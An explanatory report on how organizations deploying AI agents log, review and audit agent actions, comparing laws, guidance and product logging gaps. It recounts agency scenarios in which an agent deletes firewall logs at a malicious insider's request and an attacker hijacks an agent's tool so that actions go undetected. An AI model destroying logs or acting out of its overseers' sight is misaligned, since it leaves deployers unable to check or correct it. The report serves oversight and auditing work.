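# Whether organizations that deploy AI agents can log, review and audit what the agents do

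## How AI agents' actions are logged, reviewed and audited

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as email, databases, browsers or code. Companies and public bodies use agents for office work such as answering customers, processing invoices and fixing software. The software around an agent can record each step, and people or other programs can read the records to check what the agent did. Many proposals for overseeing agents, and some laws, assume that the organization running the agent can keep and check these records.

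The deployer is the organization that uses the agent in its own operations. The provider is the company that builds or sells the model or the agent product. A retailer that subscribes to a customer service agent is a deployer, and the software company that sells the subscription is the provider. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides record-keeping between the two. Developers build the logging, while deployers configure it, protect the records and set up monitoring and alerts.

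NIST, the US standards agency, defines a log as "a record of the events occurring within an organization's systems and networks". In practice, software adds a time-stamped entry to the log for each event, such as a file access or a tool call (an agent's request to another program). A session record is fuller and contains the whole sequence of prompts, outputs, tool calls and results from one agent task.

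In a review, a person or program examines records to find actions that need a response. An audit later reconstructs what happened and checks it against rules. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing, a process, from auditability, a property of the system. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an audit.

Larger organizations often have a security operations center (SOC), a team that watches their systems for security problems and responds to them. Its main tool is usually a SIEM (security information and event management), software that gathers logs from many systems and raises alerts. Much of what a SOC has to watch is now software as a service (SaaS), which runs on other companies' computers and which customers use over the internet by subscription. Organizations tend to accumulate more subscriptions than they track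 centrally, which is called SaaS sprawl.

### An example: one refund

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to handle complaints and requires a supervisor to approve any refund above $50. Maria, a support employee, tells the agent to clear the complaints inbox.

1. The agent reads a message from a customer whose lamp arrived broken.
2. It sends the order number to the order system, and receives the item, the price of $84 and the identifier of the original card payment.
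3. It sends that identifier and the amount to the payment system, which makes the refund and returns a confirmation.
4. It passes a short note to the mail system, which sends it to the customer.

At each step the model produces text that names a tool and its inputs. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. A session record would hold all of this, including the complaint itself, but the logs hold much less. The log lines below are invented, but their fields come from Anthropic's *Monitoring*, which documents the company's desktop agent Cowork; Stripe's *The Refund object*, which documents a widely used payment system; and CodeTwo's *Message tracking in Microsoft 365 (Exchange Online)*.

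```
AGENT PRODUCT
2026-12-01T10:14:07Z  tool_result  session.id=7f3a
user.email=maria@shop.example  tool_name=create_refund
success=true  decision_type=accept  decision_source=config

PAYMENT SYSTEM
id=re_81Q  amount=8400  currency=usd  charge=ch_55T
created=1796120046  reason=null  status=succeeded

MAIL SYSTEM
2026-12-01 10:14:31  from=support@shop.example
to=j.lee@mail.example  subject="Your refund"
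size=14KB  status=Delivered
```

The agent product's log line records Maria's address and a successful refund call. It omits the refund amount and order number because Anthropic exports only metadata unless an administrator turns on the capture of tool details. The last field indicates that a setting let the call through, rather than a person clicking "allow", but the line doesn't show which setting or who chose it. If the retailer ran the agent under a shared support account, the address would not identify a person.

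The payment line has the exact amount, but the reason is empty. Stripe accepts only three reasons from businesses (duplicate, fraudulent, or requested by the customer), so "the lamp arrived broken" would not fit in that field. The line also has no field for the employee or agent that requested the refund. Developers can attach their own data to a refund. If they attach the session identifier, the retailer can match the payment line to the agent line with certainty. Otherwise, an investigator has to match them by time, which is harder on a busy day.

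The mail line shows that a message arrived, but not its text. If the agent had pasted another customer's home address into the message, the line would look the same.

Nobody could tell from these three lines whether a supervisor agreed to the refund. Nian and colleagues formalize this problem. Take a rule π that a machine could check, such as "refunds above $50 need prior approval", and a log L. Checking the log can show that the action complied, that it violated the rule, or that the question is undecidable, written π(L) = ⊥. If the rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the result is always ⊥. Logging more refunds without an approval field does not change this.

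Proposals for better records focus on linking the facts about an action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that a record connect the original request, the scope of the permission, the relevant policy, the tool call, the data touched, the time, and any check or escalation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar list and adds the chain of delegation at the time of the call. It also notes that links showing where each piece of information came from take the most resources to record and search at scale.

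Some products already log much of what an agent does, though products vary considerably. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes an agent that investigates faults in cloud systems and automatically logs nine types of event, including the input and output of every tool call and each human approval or rejection. A shared identifier lets an investigator follow one request from start to finish. However, the fields common to all events identify only the agent and the conversation, not a person.

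### Five conditions for oversight

For logs to give the retailer oversight of its agent, five conditions must all hold:

- Recording: the software records the action in enough detail to tell what happened.
- Access: the deployer can get the record.
- Attribution: the deployer can tie the record to a particular agent, a person and a permission.
- Review: a person or a program examines the record.
- Response: someone can act on what the review finds, in time for it to matter.

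If no supervisor agreed to the $84 refund, and the agent is making the same mistake with every complaint above $50, a failure in any one of the five could let the mistake continue.

Recording fails most easily because of a default setting. Cowork exports its events through OpenTelemetry, an open project that publishes common formats for software records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and an identifier for each tool call an agent makes, and makes the arguments and results optional. It also says that software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default. This default is sensible because such content is often large and sensitive, storage costs money, and privacy rules may restrict who can see it. For production systems with a lot of data, OpenTelemetry suggests storing the content separately, under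 its own access controls, with a reference in the log. But a retailer that keeps the defaults gets a list of refund calls without amounts, so it cannot see which refunds exceeded $50.

An organization can fail to get a record even when the agent product creates one properly. In the example, three different companies may hold the three lines. The Cowork export, which Anthropic offers on its Team and Enterprise plans, sends nothing until an administrator enters a destination, and the new setting does not apply to sessions that are already open. If the organization restricts network traffic and has not put the destination on its list of allowed addresses, the product drops the data without showing an error, so an administrator could switch the export on and receive nothing.

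It can be hard to tell from a log who took an action, because agents often use someone else's identity. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent uses a person's credentials, every later log attributes the action to that person. Agents may also share an API key, a secret code that one program presents to another to prove that it has permission. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, any person, agent or system holding an account's main secret key can issue refunds. If the retailer's website, accounting software and agent all use that key, the payment records cannot show which one issued a refund. Stripe recommends a separate, restricted key for each service, which lets staff view the request log for each key. That would link the refund to the agent, but still not to Maria. Churnkey, a company that sells software for subscription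 businesses, labels changes made with an API key "API key (no user)" in its activity log because keys do not belong to a person, according to its *Activity Log* page.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a more complete remedy, a credential with separate identifiers for the human and for the agent acting on that person's behalf, so that the system receiving the request can log both. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the identifier should distinguish individual copies of an agent. If the retailer runs twenty copies and one has a faulty setting, reviewers can't tell from the name "the complaints agent" which copy acted.

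Review fails if nobody reads the logs, or if whoever reads them cannot recognize the problem. The log line for the refund looks normal because it shows a successful call by an authorized user. To catch the mistake, the retailer would need a SIEM rule that compares refunds above $50 with supervisors' approvals, and the data would have to include both. A badly tuned rule can cause alert fatigue, in which staff who handle many alerts, most of them false or unimportant, become less attentive and careful over time.

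Responding to a problem requires authority as well as knowledge. The retailer can stop the refunds by cancelling the agent's key, which blocks any further calls to the payment system. But if an analyst spots the pattern on a Friday evening and the only administrator who can cancel the key is back on Monday, the agent keeps issuing refunds all weekend.

Nian and colleagues also name five conditions, but theirs cover only the evidence. An auditor must be able to recover the action, see its context (including retries and approvals), check it against policy, trace who was responsible, and trust that nobody has altered the record. They treat the time between a violation and its discovery as a measure of quality, not a requirement, so a system can count as auditable under their definition even if a violation goes unnoticed for months. That definition is sensible for auditors, who work after the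 fact, but a deployer that has to limit the damage also needs review and response.

### Three uses of logs and their time limits

How quickly deployers have to log, review and audit an agent's actions depends on what the logs are for. Deployers use logs to stop an action under way, to find harm soon afterwards, and to reconstruct events months later.

Stopping an action leaves the least time, and an ordinary log cannot do it alone. Cowork writes its tool-result line after the tool has finished, when the refund already exists, so something has to intercept the call first. With Stripe, a retailer can tag a key as belonging to an autonomous agent, and Stripe's *API keys* gives processing refunds as an example of such an agent's work. Default rules then hold each refund until a designated reviewer approves it. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains that the agent's software can attach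 a justification, that the account's security history records the approval or denial, and that a request nobody approves lapses after 14 days. In the lamp example, the justification would supply the missing reason, and the security history would show that the refund was approved. This process takes up a reviewer's time and makes the customer wait.

A program can make the check much faster. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, software that examines each tool call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. The check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, against the 1 to 30 seconds that a language model typically takes to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The timing is good evidence that such checks add little delay. The perfect score is weaker evidence of how well they work, since the attacks were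 a curated set. Aegis could stop an $84 refund made without a supervisor's agreement only if the retailer had written the $50 rule into its policies, because such a refund does not look like an attack.

How soon a deployer needs to find harm depends on how fast the harm grows. If an agent makes forty mistaken refunds of $84 a day, the retailer loses $3,360 a day, so checking the logs daily might be tolerable, but checking them weekly would allow expensive losses. If the agent is emailing customers' addresses to strangers, even a day is too long. Security teams measure a similar delay, called dwell time, as the number of days between an intruder's entry and its detection. Besides fixed rules, a deployer can use software that learns an agent's normal pattern of tool calls and flags departures from it, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes. This software might catch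 a sudden jump in refunds, but it would probably miss a mistake the agent had made since its first day, because the mistake would be part of the normal pattern.

A deployer can wait to reconstruct what an agent did, but the records may become unavailable in the meantime. Suppose a dispute over the lamp reaches the retailer's lawyers five months later. Stripe shows its customers requests that change something, such as a refund, for 15 months, but requests that only read data for 31 days. The retailer could still see the refund request, but not whether the agent had looked up the original payment first. The delivery record would also be unavailable, because Exchange Online's message trace goes back 90 days, according to Microsoft's *New Message trace in Exchange admin center in Exchange Online*. If the retailer used Checkout.com for payments instead, it could no longer see the refund request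 either, since that company's *API logs* page gives a window of 30 days. A deployer that needs the records for longer has to copy them into its own storage before these periods end.

The lawyers would also want information that no log of the session contains. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a hypothetical bank that receives a complaint months after its chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to find out which version of the model was answering, which prompt templates and settings were active, and who had approved them. In many organizations that information is scattered across configuration files, development tools and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose keeping it in an audit trail, a single chronological record that includes both approvals and technical changes.

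Months later, with money at stake, the other side may also question whether the records are genuine. Conventional logs are weak evidence because, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* notes, the party whose conduct is in question writes, stores and displays them. One technical safeguard is hash-chaining, in which the software adds to each entry a short code computed from the previous entry. If someone later changes an entry, the code in the next entry no longer matches. A digital signature also lets an outsider verify the record without relying on the original system.

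Not much can replace logs that are missing entirely. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text agents generate, so an auditor can later identify which agent wrote which passage. With all identifying labels removed, it attributed 21.5% to 24.5% of the output to the right agent, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives. The deployer has to install it in advance, and it cannot show whether an action followed the rules.

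## What oversight proposals and laws expect of deployers

Oversight proposals and laws differ on whether the deployer or the provider should make and keep records of what AI agents do. They are much less specific about who should read the records and how quickly, and they do not estimate how many people a deployer would need or what the work would cost.

### Records in the provider's hands

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, made an early and detailed case for such records. They argue that effective governance requires information about "where, why, how, and by whom AI agents are used", because an agent can take many consequential actions before a person notices. They assess three measures:

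- Agent identifiers show that an agent, or one particular agent, took part in an interaction. A request to a payment system could carry an identifier in a header, a short label that travels with the request. An attached "agent card" could list the agent's permissions and goals, and the people and companies responsible for it.
- Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, and flags or blocks problems.
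- Activity logs record selected inputs and outputs, so that investigators can later trace harm to its cause.

Chan and colleagues give most of this work to "the deployer", but they use that word for the company that operates an agent and serves it to users. In the refund example, that company is the provider and the retailer is a user. Giving the provider this work makes technical sense because everything the agent reads and writes passes through its systems. However, Chan and colleagues think real-time monitoring is best suited to violations of clear rules, and the provider wouldn't know about a rule such as the $50 refund limit unless the retailer supplied it.

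The paper gives no fixed period for keeping logs. Some harm appears slowly, such as bias in an agent that hires staff, so logs may have to outlast the agent. The paper acknowledges that detailed logs cost more and take more expertise to analyze, and it leaves the practical problems of automation and human review to other work. It therefore supports the claim that providers can record what agents do, but it is not evidence that anyone can keep up with reading the records.

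Privacy is a reason to record less. If an agent does much of a person's work, information about the agent is close to information about the person. Business customers also want to keep their data confidential, and Chan and colleagues note that some cloud companies offered language models on terms that ruled out logging. Under its version of these terms, Google kept logs for 72 hours. A retailer that chose such terms to protect its customers' addresses could not get a record of last month's refunds from the provider. Chan and colleagues suggest easing the conflict between privacy and oversight by limiting what each party can see. For example, a regulator might see only summary statistics unless it showed a compelling need for records that identify people.

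The plan also depends on an intermediary provider, but an organization can instead download a model and run its agent on its own or rented computers. The Singapore Consensus puts downloadable models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so this is a realistic option for many deployers. The deployer then controls all the records but also has to create them. Chan and colleagues suggest two outside checks. Companies that rent out computing power could ask large customers to prove that they have adopted visibility measures, and tool companies could refuse requests from agents without identifiers. An agent could avoid the second check by using a website the way a person does.

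Both checks could concentrate power. A few companies dominate the market for rented computing, so if they monitored their customers, they would be monitoring much of society. If useful services accepted only agents from certified providers, users would feel pressure to choose those providers, however intrusive their logging. Chan and colleagues suggest exploring voluntary standards, and requiring identifiers only for riskier tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens. They also suggest that regulators could require some businesses that use agents, such as those above a certain size, to adopt visibility measures. This is the closest they come to proposing a duty for organizations in the retailer's position. They do not call for adopting any of these measures immediately.

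### Duties for the deployer

Two documents from 2026 assign duties directly to organizations that use agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, appeared in May. The Singapore Consensus followed in July, with a companion report on managing the risks of agents.

The six agencies address their advice on monitoring and auditing to vendors and "operators", a group that includes deployers. They list 14 practices. Among other things, an operator should:

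- monitor prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions
- log changes to an agent's identity and privileges
- check the agent's own reports against system logs, using several independent monitoring systems
- compare the agent's current goals with an approved baseline before it acts.

This is far more than the metadata that Cowork exports by default.

The agencies also want deployers to protect the logs from the agent. In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access to install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them.

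The agencies recommend that developers give each agent its own cryptographic identity so that actions can be attributed to it. They also recommend a registry of approved agents, which staff periodically compare with the agents that are running. The Singapore Consensus makes deployers responsible for managing an agent's credentials over time, including rechecking them when the underlying model changes.

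Under the Consensus's principle of auditability, authorized parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a task and afterwards. Developers have to build logging that captures more than tool calls and results. It should also show how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. A deployer can't add this later if the product never recorded it, so its duty to configure and protect the logs depends on what the developer built. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep their records coherent. The retailer could take on that job without realizing it, by connecting its complaints agent to another company's delivery agent.

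The agencies recommend combining human reviewers with automated analysis and prioritizing serious incidents, such as those where a safeguard triggered or a person refused an action. The Singapore Consensus lets deployers choose a mix of approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted review, depending on the risk and whether the action is reversible.

Neither document specifies how much work this requires. The agencies ask for "continuous" monitoring and "regular" audits, but they do not say how soon someone should look at an alert or how long to keep the logs. The Consensus's auditability principle sets no time periods either. Neither document suggests staffing levels, although the agencies' prerequisites include incident response teams and regular tests of them, which a small deployer may not have. The retailer could not tell from this guidance whether checking the refund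 log weekly would be enough, though flexible wording is reasonable in guidance that has to cover both calendar assistants and critical infrastructure.

### Limits that the guidance acknowledges

The agencies acknowledge that much of this is difficult. Long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make agents' logs very large, and the content is often repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight. An agent's processes "can outpace human monitoring capability", and its tools may operate outside the monitored area. The agencies recommend storage-efficient logging that does not lose critical information, but they do not explain how a deployer would know in advance which information will be critical.

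Even a complete log can mislead reviewers. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and inherits the agent's access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because every action carries the trusted agent's identity, and this delays detection.

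*Governing AI Agents* (2025) says that designers can make agents produce detailed records automatically, which arguably makes their actions easier to follow than those of human workers. But it also says that agents act too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring to handle.

The Singapore Consensus considers it impossible for people to approve every action when agents carry out long sequences of them. It cites submissions to NIST in which the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity warn of approval fatigue, where people who get many confirmation requests start approving them without scrutiny. Microsoft proposed sending people only the actions that are uncertain or have a higher impact. This would reduce the number of requests, but it depends on sorting the actions correctly, and an $84 refund might look neither uncertain nor important.

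The agencies respond to these limits mainly by advising organizations to restrict what agents do. They recommend that organizations "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", start small, and expand an agent's access gradually. They also suggest considering whether a simpler tool would do the job, or whether the organization could drop the task. If deployers followed this advice, weak review would matter less, because the errors that reviewers missed would usually be small.

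However, the deployer decides what counts as low-risk. The agencies ask it to classify an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. One mistaken refund of $84 scores low on impact, but forty a day for several months would not. Agents are also already used beyond what the agencies advise. The agencies write that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors".

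### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of these duties legally binding. The law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes the changes EU legislators made in July 2026. The Act defines a deployer as an organization that uses an AI system "under its authority", so the retailer would be one.

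The logging duties cover only high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under the safety laws in Annex I. An agent that only issues refunds would probably be in neither group, but if the retailer also used an agent to shortlist job applicants, that would be an Annex III use.

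Article 12 requires that such a system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, support the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for the hiring agent, so its provider has a lot of room to decide what to record.

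Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

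The Act does not specify how many overseers a deployer needs or how often they should check the system, and it lets deployers organize their own resources. For biometric identification, though, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

The Act sets deadlines for responding to a problem, but not for finding one. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay", and suspend use. It must also immediately report any serious incident it identifies. Both deadlines start only once the deployer knows of the problem or has reason to suspect it. If the hiring agent starts rejecting qualified applicants in January and nobody looks at its logs until May, the deadlines might not start until then.

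### Logs "under their control"

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep only the logs "under their control", and Article 19 limits the provider's duty in the same way. Neither article defines control, so which logs each must keep depends on how the retailer obtains the hiring agent.

If the retailer runs the agent on its own servers, it controls the logs and has to keep them. If it subscribes to a hosted product and only the provider can reach the logs, the provider has to keep them instead. The records still exist in that case, so the phrase is less of a loophole than it first appears. The provider's instructions must describe, "where relevant", how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. But the articles on logging and deployers' duties do not expressly entitle a deployer to a copy, so the retailer would need to secure one in its contract.

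The answer is less clear if the product can export logs but the retailer has never turned the export on. The retailer might argue that the system generated no logs for it to keep. That argument is weak if the instructions tell deployers to turn logging on, because Article 26(1) requires them to use the system according to its instructions. If the instructions don't mention logging, the outcome is uncertain.

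Neither article covers records that other companies' software makes, such as the mail system's record that a rejected applicant received the agent's email. The six-month minimum would therefore not extend Exchange Online's 90-day limit.

The phrase excuses a deployer from storing logs that it does not hold, but the deployer still has the other duties in Article 26, such as assigning competent people, monitoring the system and reporting incidents. A deployer without the logs must therefore monitor the system with less information.

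Under Article 25, a deployer also takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The retailer could do this by buying a general office agent and setting it to rank job applicants. It would then have to ensure that the agent met Article 12, even though another company built the logging. The original provider would normally have to help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers were not to turn its system into a high-risk one.

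The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so nobody can measure how well deployers meet the logging and monitoring duties of Article 26. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 for those in Annex I products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies made compliance more burdensome than expected. Partly because of the burden on smaller companies, it also relaxes a duty on staff training. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support it.

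### Guidance for US brokers and federal standards

The 2026 oversight report from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, was its first to discuss the risks of agents, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The AI section of FINRA's report, *GenAI*, suggests storing logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and having people check outputs regularly for errors. For agents, it adds that firms might consider how to track actions and decisions, and where to put a person in the loop. It also warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace.

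FINRA says firms "may want to consider" all of this, and gives no retention periods or staffing levels for agents. Its existing rules still apply whatever technology firms use. Rule 3110 requires a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits the firm's business, so a firm that let an agent trade without adequate supervision could break that rule.

*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, observes that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. He lists the types of agent that firms are beginning to explore, including ones that execute trades or look for market manipulation. These are not the low-risk tasks that the six security agencies recommend. The post states that it creates no new requirements. FINRA has since published its report for 2027, and Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts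 AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, writes that FINRA wants firms to tighten their controls on AI.

NIST's work on agents was at an earlier stage when the Singapore Consensus described it in July 2026. NIST had launched an initiative on agent standards, asked companies for information about agent security, and planned a series of reports on security controls. Its cybersecurity center argued that organizations cannot benefit from agents without understanding how identification and authorization apply to agents. That argument concerns attribution much more than review. The US government's logging memoranda for its own agencies are more specific, and auditors have checked whether the agencies comply.

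### How the texts cover the five conditions

The texts are most specific about recording and least specific about review. Only the AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs.

| Text | Recording | Access | Attribution | Review | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Provider logs selected inputs and outputs | Depends on privacy terms | Identifiers link an agent to its user and the companies behind it | Automated monitoring; leaves human review to other work | Provider can block or pause the agent |
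| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Prompts, tool calls, reasoning and actions | Assumes that operators can get the logs | Separate cryptographic identity for each agent | People and software; no timetable or staffing level | Human approval for high-impact actions; tested response plans |
| Singapore Consensus | Developer builds the logging; deployer configures it | Authorized parties must be able to reconstruct actions | Unique identifiers; deployer manages credentials | Deployer chooses the method; no timetable or staffing level | Developer builds ways to stop the agent; deployer decides when to use them |
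| EU AI Act (high-risk systems only) | System must be able to log events; few mandatory fields | Deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months; no express right to others | Logs must identify people only for biometric checks | Competent people must monitor; no set frequency | Deployer must suspend use and report risks |
| FINRA | Optional logs of prompts, outputs and model versions | Not addressed | Optional tracking of agents' actions | Optional human checks; general duty to supervise | Optional limits on what agents can do |

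## Tests of the logs that agent products supply

Whether a deployer can get good records depends on what the agent product supplies, though the laws and guidance are mostly written as if any deployer could get them. Some products record far more than they did at the start of 2026, but the records still have gaps, and a deployer could overlook some of these gaps even after reading the documentation carefully.

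### A test of Copilot Studio

Organizations use Microsoft Copilot Studio to build their own agents. Microsoft's documentation lists the administrative events (changes that people make to an agent) that the product logs, and says this logging is on by default for all customers. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, compared that list with the actual logs. Knowles works for Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software.

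In late August 2025, the Datadog team created a new agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They then searched Microsoft's central audit log for the matching entries. After 30 minutes they found only two types of entry related to Copilot Studio, one for creating the agent and one for a general request to the software. They waited 24 hours in case the other entries were slow to arrive, but no more appeared. Four documented types of event were missing:

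- changes to how users sign in to the agent
- changes to the agent's connection to Application Insights, a Microsoft monitoring service that can store its conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version of the agent.

People do these things to an agent, but an auditor often needs to know about them to explain what the agent did. If a retailer's agent started approving larger refunds on a Tuesday, the publishing entry could show that someone had released a new version on Monday. The Application Insights entry could show why a week of conversations is missing.

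Datadog reported the problem on September 2. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "important" and fixed it by October 5. All four events appeared when Datadog tested again that month. Datadog had also reported a fifth event, but Microsoft replied that it was logging as intended and changed the documentation to match.

In November, the events for changes to sign-in and to Application Insights, two of the four, were missing again. Microsoft said in December that it was developing another fix. By mid-January, one of the two sometimes appeared. On March 2, 2026, Microsoft replied that its engineers could not replicate the problem. When Knowles published the findings eight days later, Datadog still could not get either event to appear consistently.

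The original finding is solid because Microsoft reproduced it. Only Datadog's tests support the later one, and Datadog sells software that monitors these same events. Still, both companies could be right, since an intermittent fault might affect only some customers' accounts.

An intermittent fault can mislead a deployer more than a constant one. If the retailer tested the log once and found the entry, it would reasonably conclude that logging worked. Months later, it might take a missing entry as evidence that nobody had changed the setting.

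Knowles tested a few administrative events in one product, so the results do not show what share of all events goes missing or how well Copilot Studio records an agent's own tool calls. In 2025 Microsoft also fixed a similar flaw that had left some file access by Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, out of customers' audit logs.

Copilot Studio also has a logging gap by design. Knowles notes that Microsoft's audit log records an interaction with an agent only if the user has signed in. If the retailer's agent answered anonymous shoppers on its website, the audit log would omit those conversations, and the retailer would have to rely on Application Insights.

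### Cowork's records during 2026

Anthropic's Cowork, the desktop agent in the refund example, had almost no central records when it launched. Its coverage then grew in steps. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), except the date for February's event export, which comes from IT Brief Australia.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
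| January 12 | Preview for some individual subscribers |
| February | Administrator controls for organizations, and a first version of event export |
| April 9 | General release, with more detailed events |
| July 7 | Cowork starts to reach the web and phones, running on Anthropic's computers |
| August 3 | Session records for those cloud sessions, in beta |
| August 11 | Session records for sessions on users' own computers, in beta |
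| August 26 | Both kinds of session record leave beta |

In late March, organizations could already use Cowork, but its activity did not appear in the audit logs, data exports or Compliance API, where an auditor would normally look (Anthropic, *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, 2026). The Compliance API lets a customer's software retrieve records from Anthropic. Cowork stored its conversation history on employees' computers, and administrators could not export it centrally. Anthropic told organizations that needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

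The only central record at that point was the event export, which uses the open OpenTelemetry standard. The agent product sends each event to a collector, a program the customer runs. The collector can remove sensitive fields and pass the event on to a SIEM, a database or several destinations at once. The common format makes it easier for the retailer to combine events from different companies' products. But most of the content is optional, so two products can both follow the standard and record very different amounts.

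In April Anthropic added events that record tool calls, files the agent read or changed, and whether a person approved each action, according to its *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*. A shared identifier links all the events that follow from one prompt.

The export later became less detailed by default. In June, Anthropic documented that every export included the text of prompts and the details of tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, current versions of the desktop app send only metadata unless an administrator installs a policy on employees' devices to include the content. The policy doesn't affect sessions that employees start on the web or a phone, or scheduled tasks that run in the cloud, so those always send only metadata. A retailer that had been checking refund amounts in the export could stop receiving them after a routine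 update.

The session records added in August are much fuller, but they came seven months after the first preview and four months after the general release. Anthropic captures sessions on users' computers only while the organization has the Compliance API switched on, and it does not list sessions that ended before capture began. A retailer that switched the API on in September therefore could not use it to investigate a mistaken refund from May.

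### What Cowork's session records include

A session record contains the user's prompts, the agent's written replies, and its tool calls with their results, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*. The record for the broken lamp would include the order number, the $84 and the text of the email to the customer. The default event export omits all three. Anthropic does not mask passwords or personal data in these records, so the retailer would have to restrict who can read them.

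Several things are still missing from the records:

- the model's internal reasoning, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the user's request) and the definitions of its tools
- images, PDFs and other content that is not text
- anything beyond the first 10,000 bytes of a tool's input or result, unless the reader asks for more, up to about a megabyte
- replies that broke off because the user's software closed the connection
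- sessions on users' computers under "zero data retention" terms, which some organizations choose for privacy
- some sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, including those that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

In their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask operators to monitor an agent's internal reasoning. A Cowork deployer can't do that with session records.

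For sessions on a user's computer, Anthropic builds the record from requests that reach its servers, so the record shows what the user asked and what the model returned, but not everything that happened on the computer. For example, if the agent wrote a short program to rename 500 invoices, the record would include the program and any text the program sent back to the model. If the program overwrote some invoices without reporting an error, the record would not show that. An organization can partly cover this gap by running its own security sensor inside the virtual machine where Cowork runs. Anthropic offers this in beta on Mac and Windows computers, but not for cloud sessions.

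It can also be hard to tell why a record is missing. An auditor who requests a session on a user's computer gets the same "not found" error whether the session never existed, belongs to an organization that the auditor's key does not cover, falls under zero data retention, or has expired. The label "not captured" on a message does not prove that Anthropic has no copy, because the company also uses that label for content that its policies withhold.

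Anthropic keeps records of sessions on users' computers for six years by default. If an organization has set its own retention limit for conversations, that limit applies instead and can be as short as 30 days. Organizations set up for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, get 30 days at most. A deployer with a 30-day limit would have to copy the records elsewhere to meet the AI Act's six-month minimum for a high-risk system.

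Cloud sessions have no default time limit. However, if a user deletes one, the organization can no longer retrieve it, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. An employee whose instructions caused a mistake could therefore delete the main record of those instructions, perhaps while tidying up old sessions. A deployer can guard against this by copying sessions regularly, but would still lose any session deleted before the next copy.

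The event export and the records of sessions on users' computers exist only if someone switches them on. Anthropic saves cloud sessions to the employee's account in any case, and the organization retrieves their records through the Compliance API. Only the organization's "primary owner" can enable that API. In a course for administrators, Anthropic recommends enabling it before employees get access, because nobody can add the missing records later. It also suggests naming someone to review the records, since it doesn't count a record as a control if no one reviews it.

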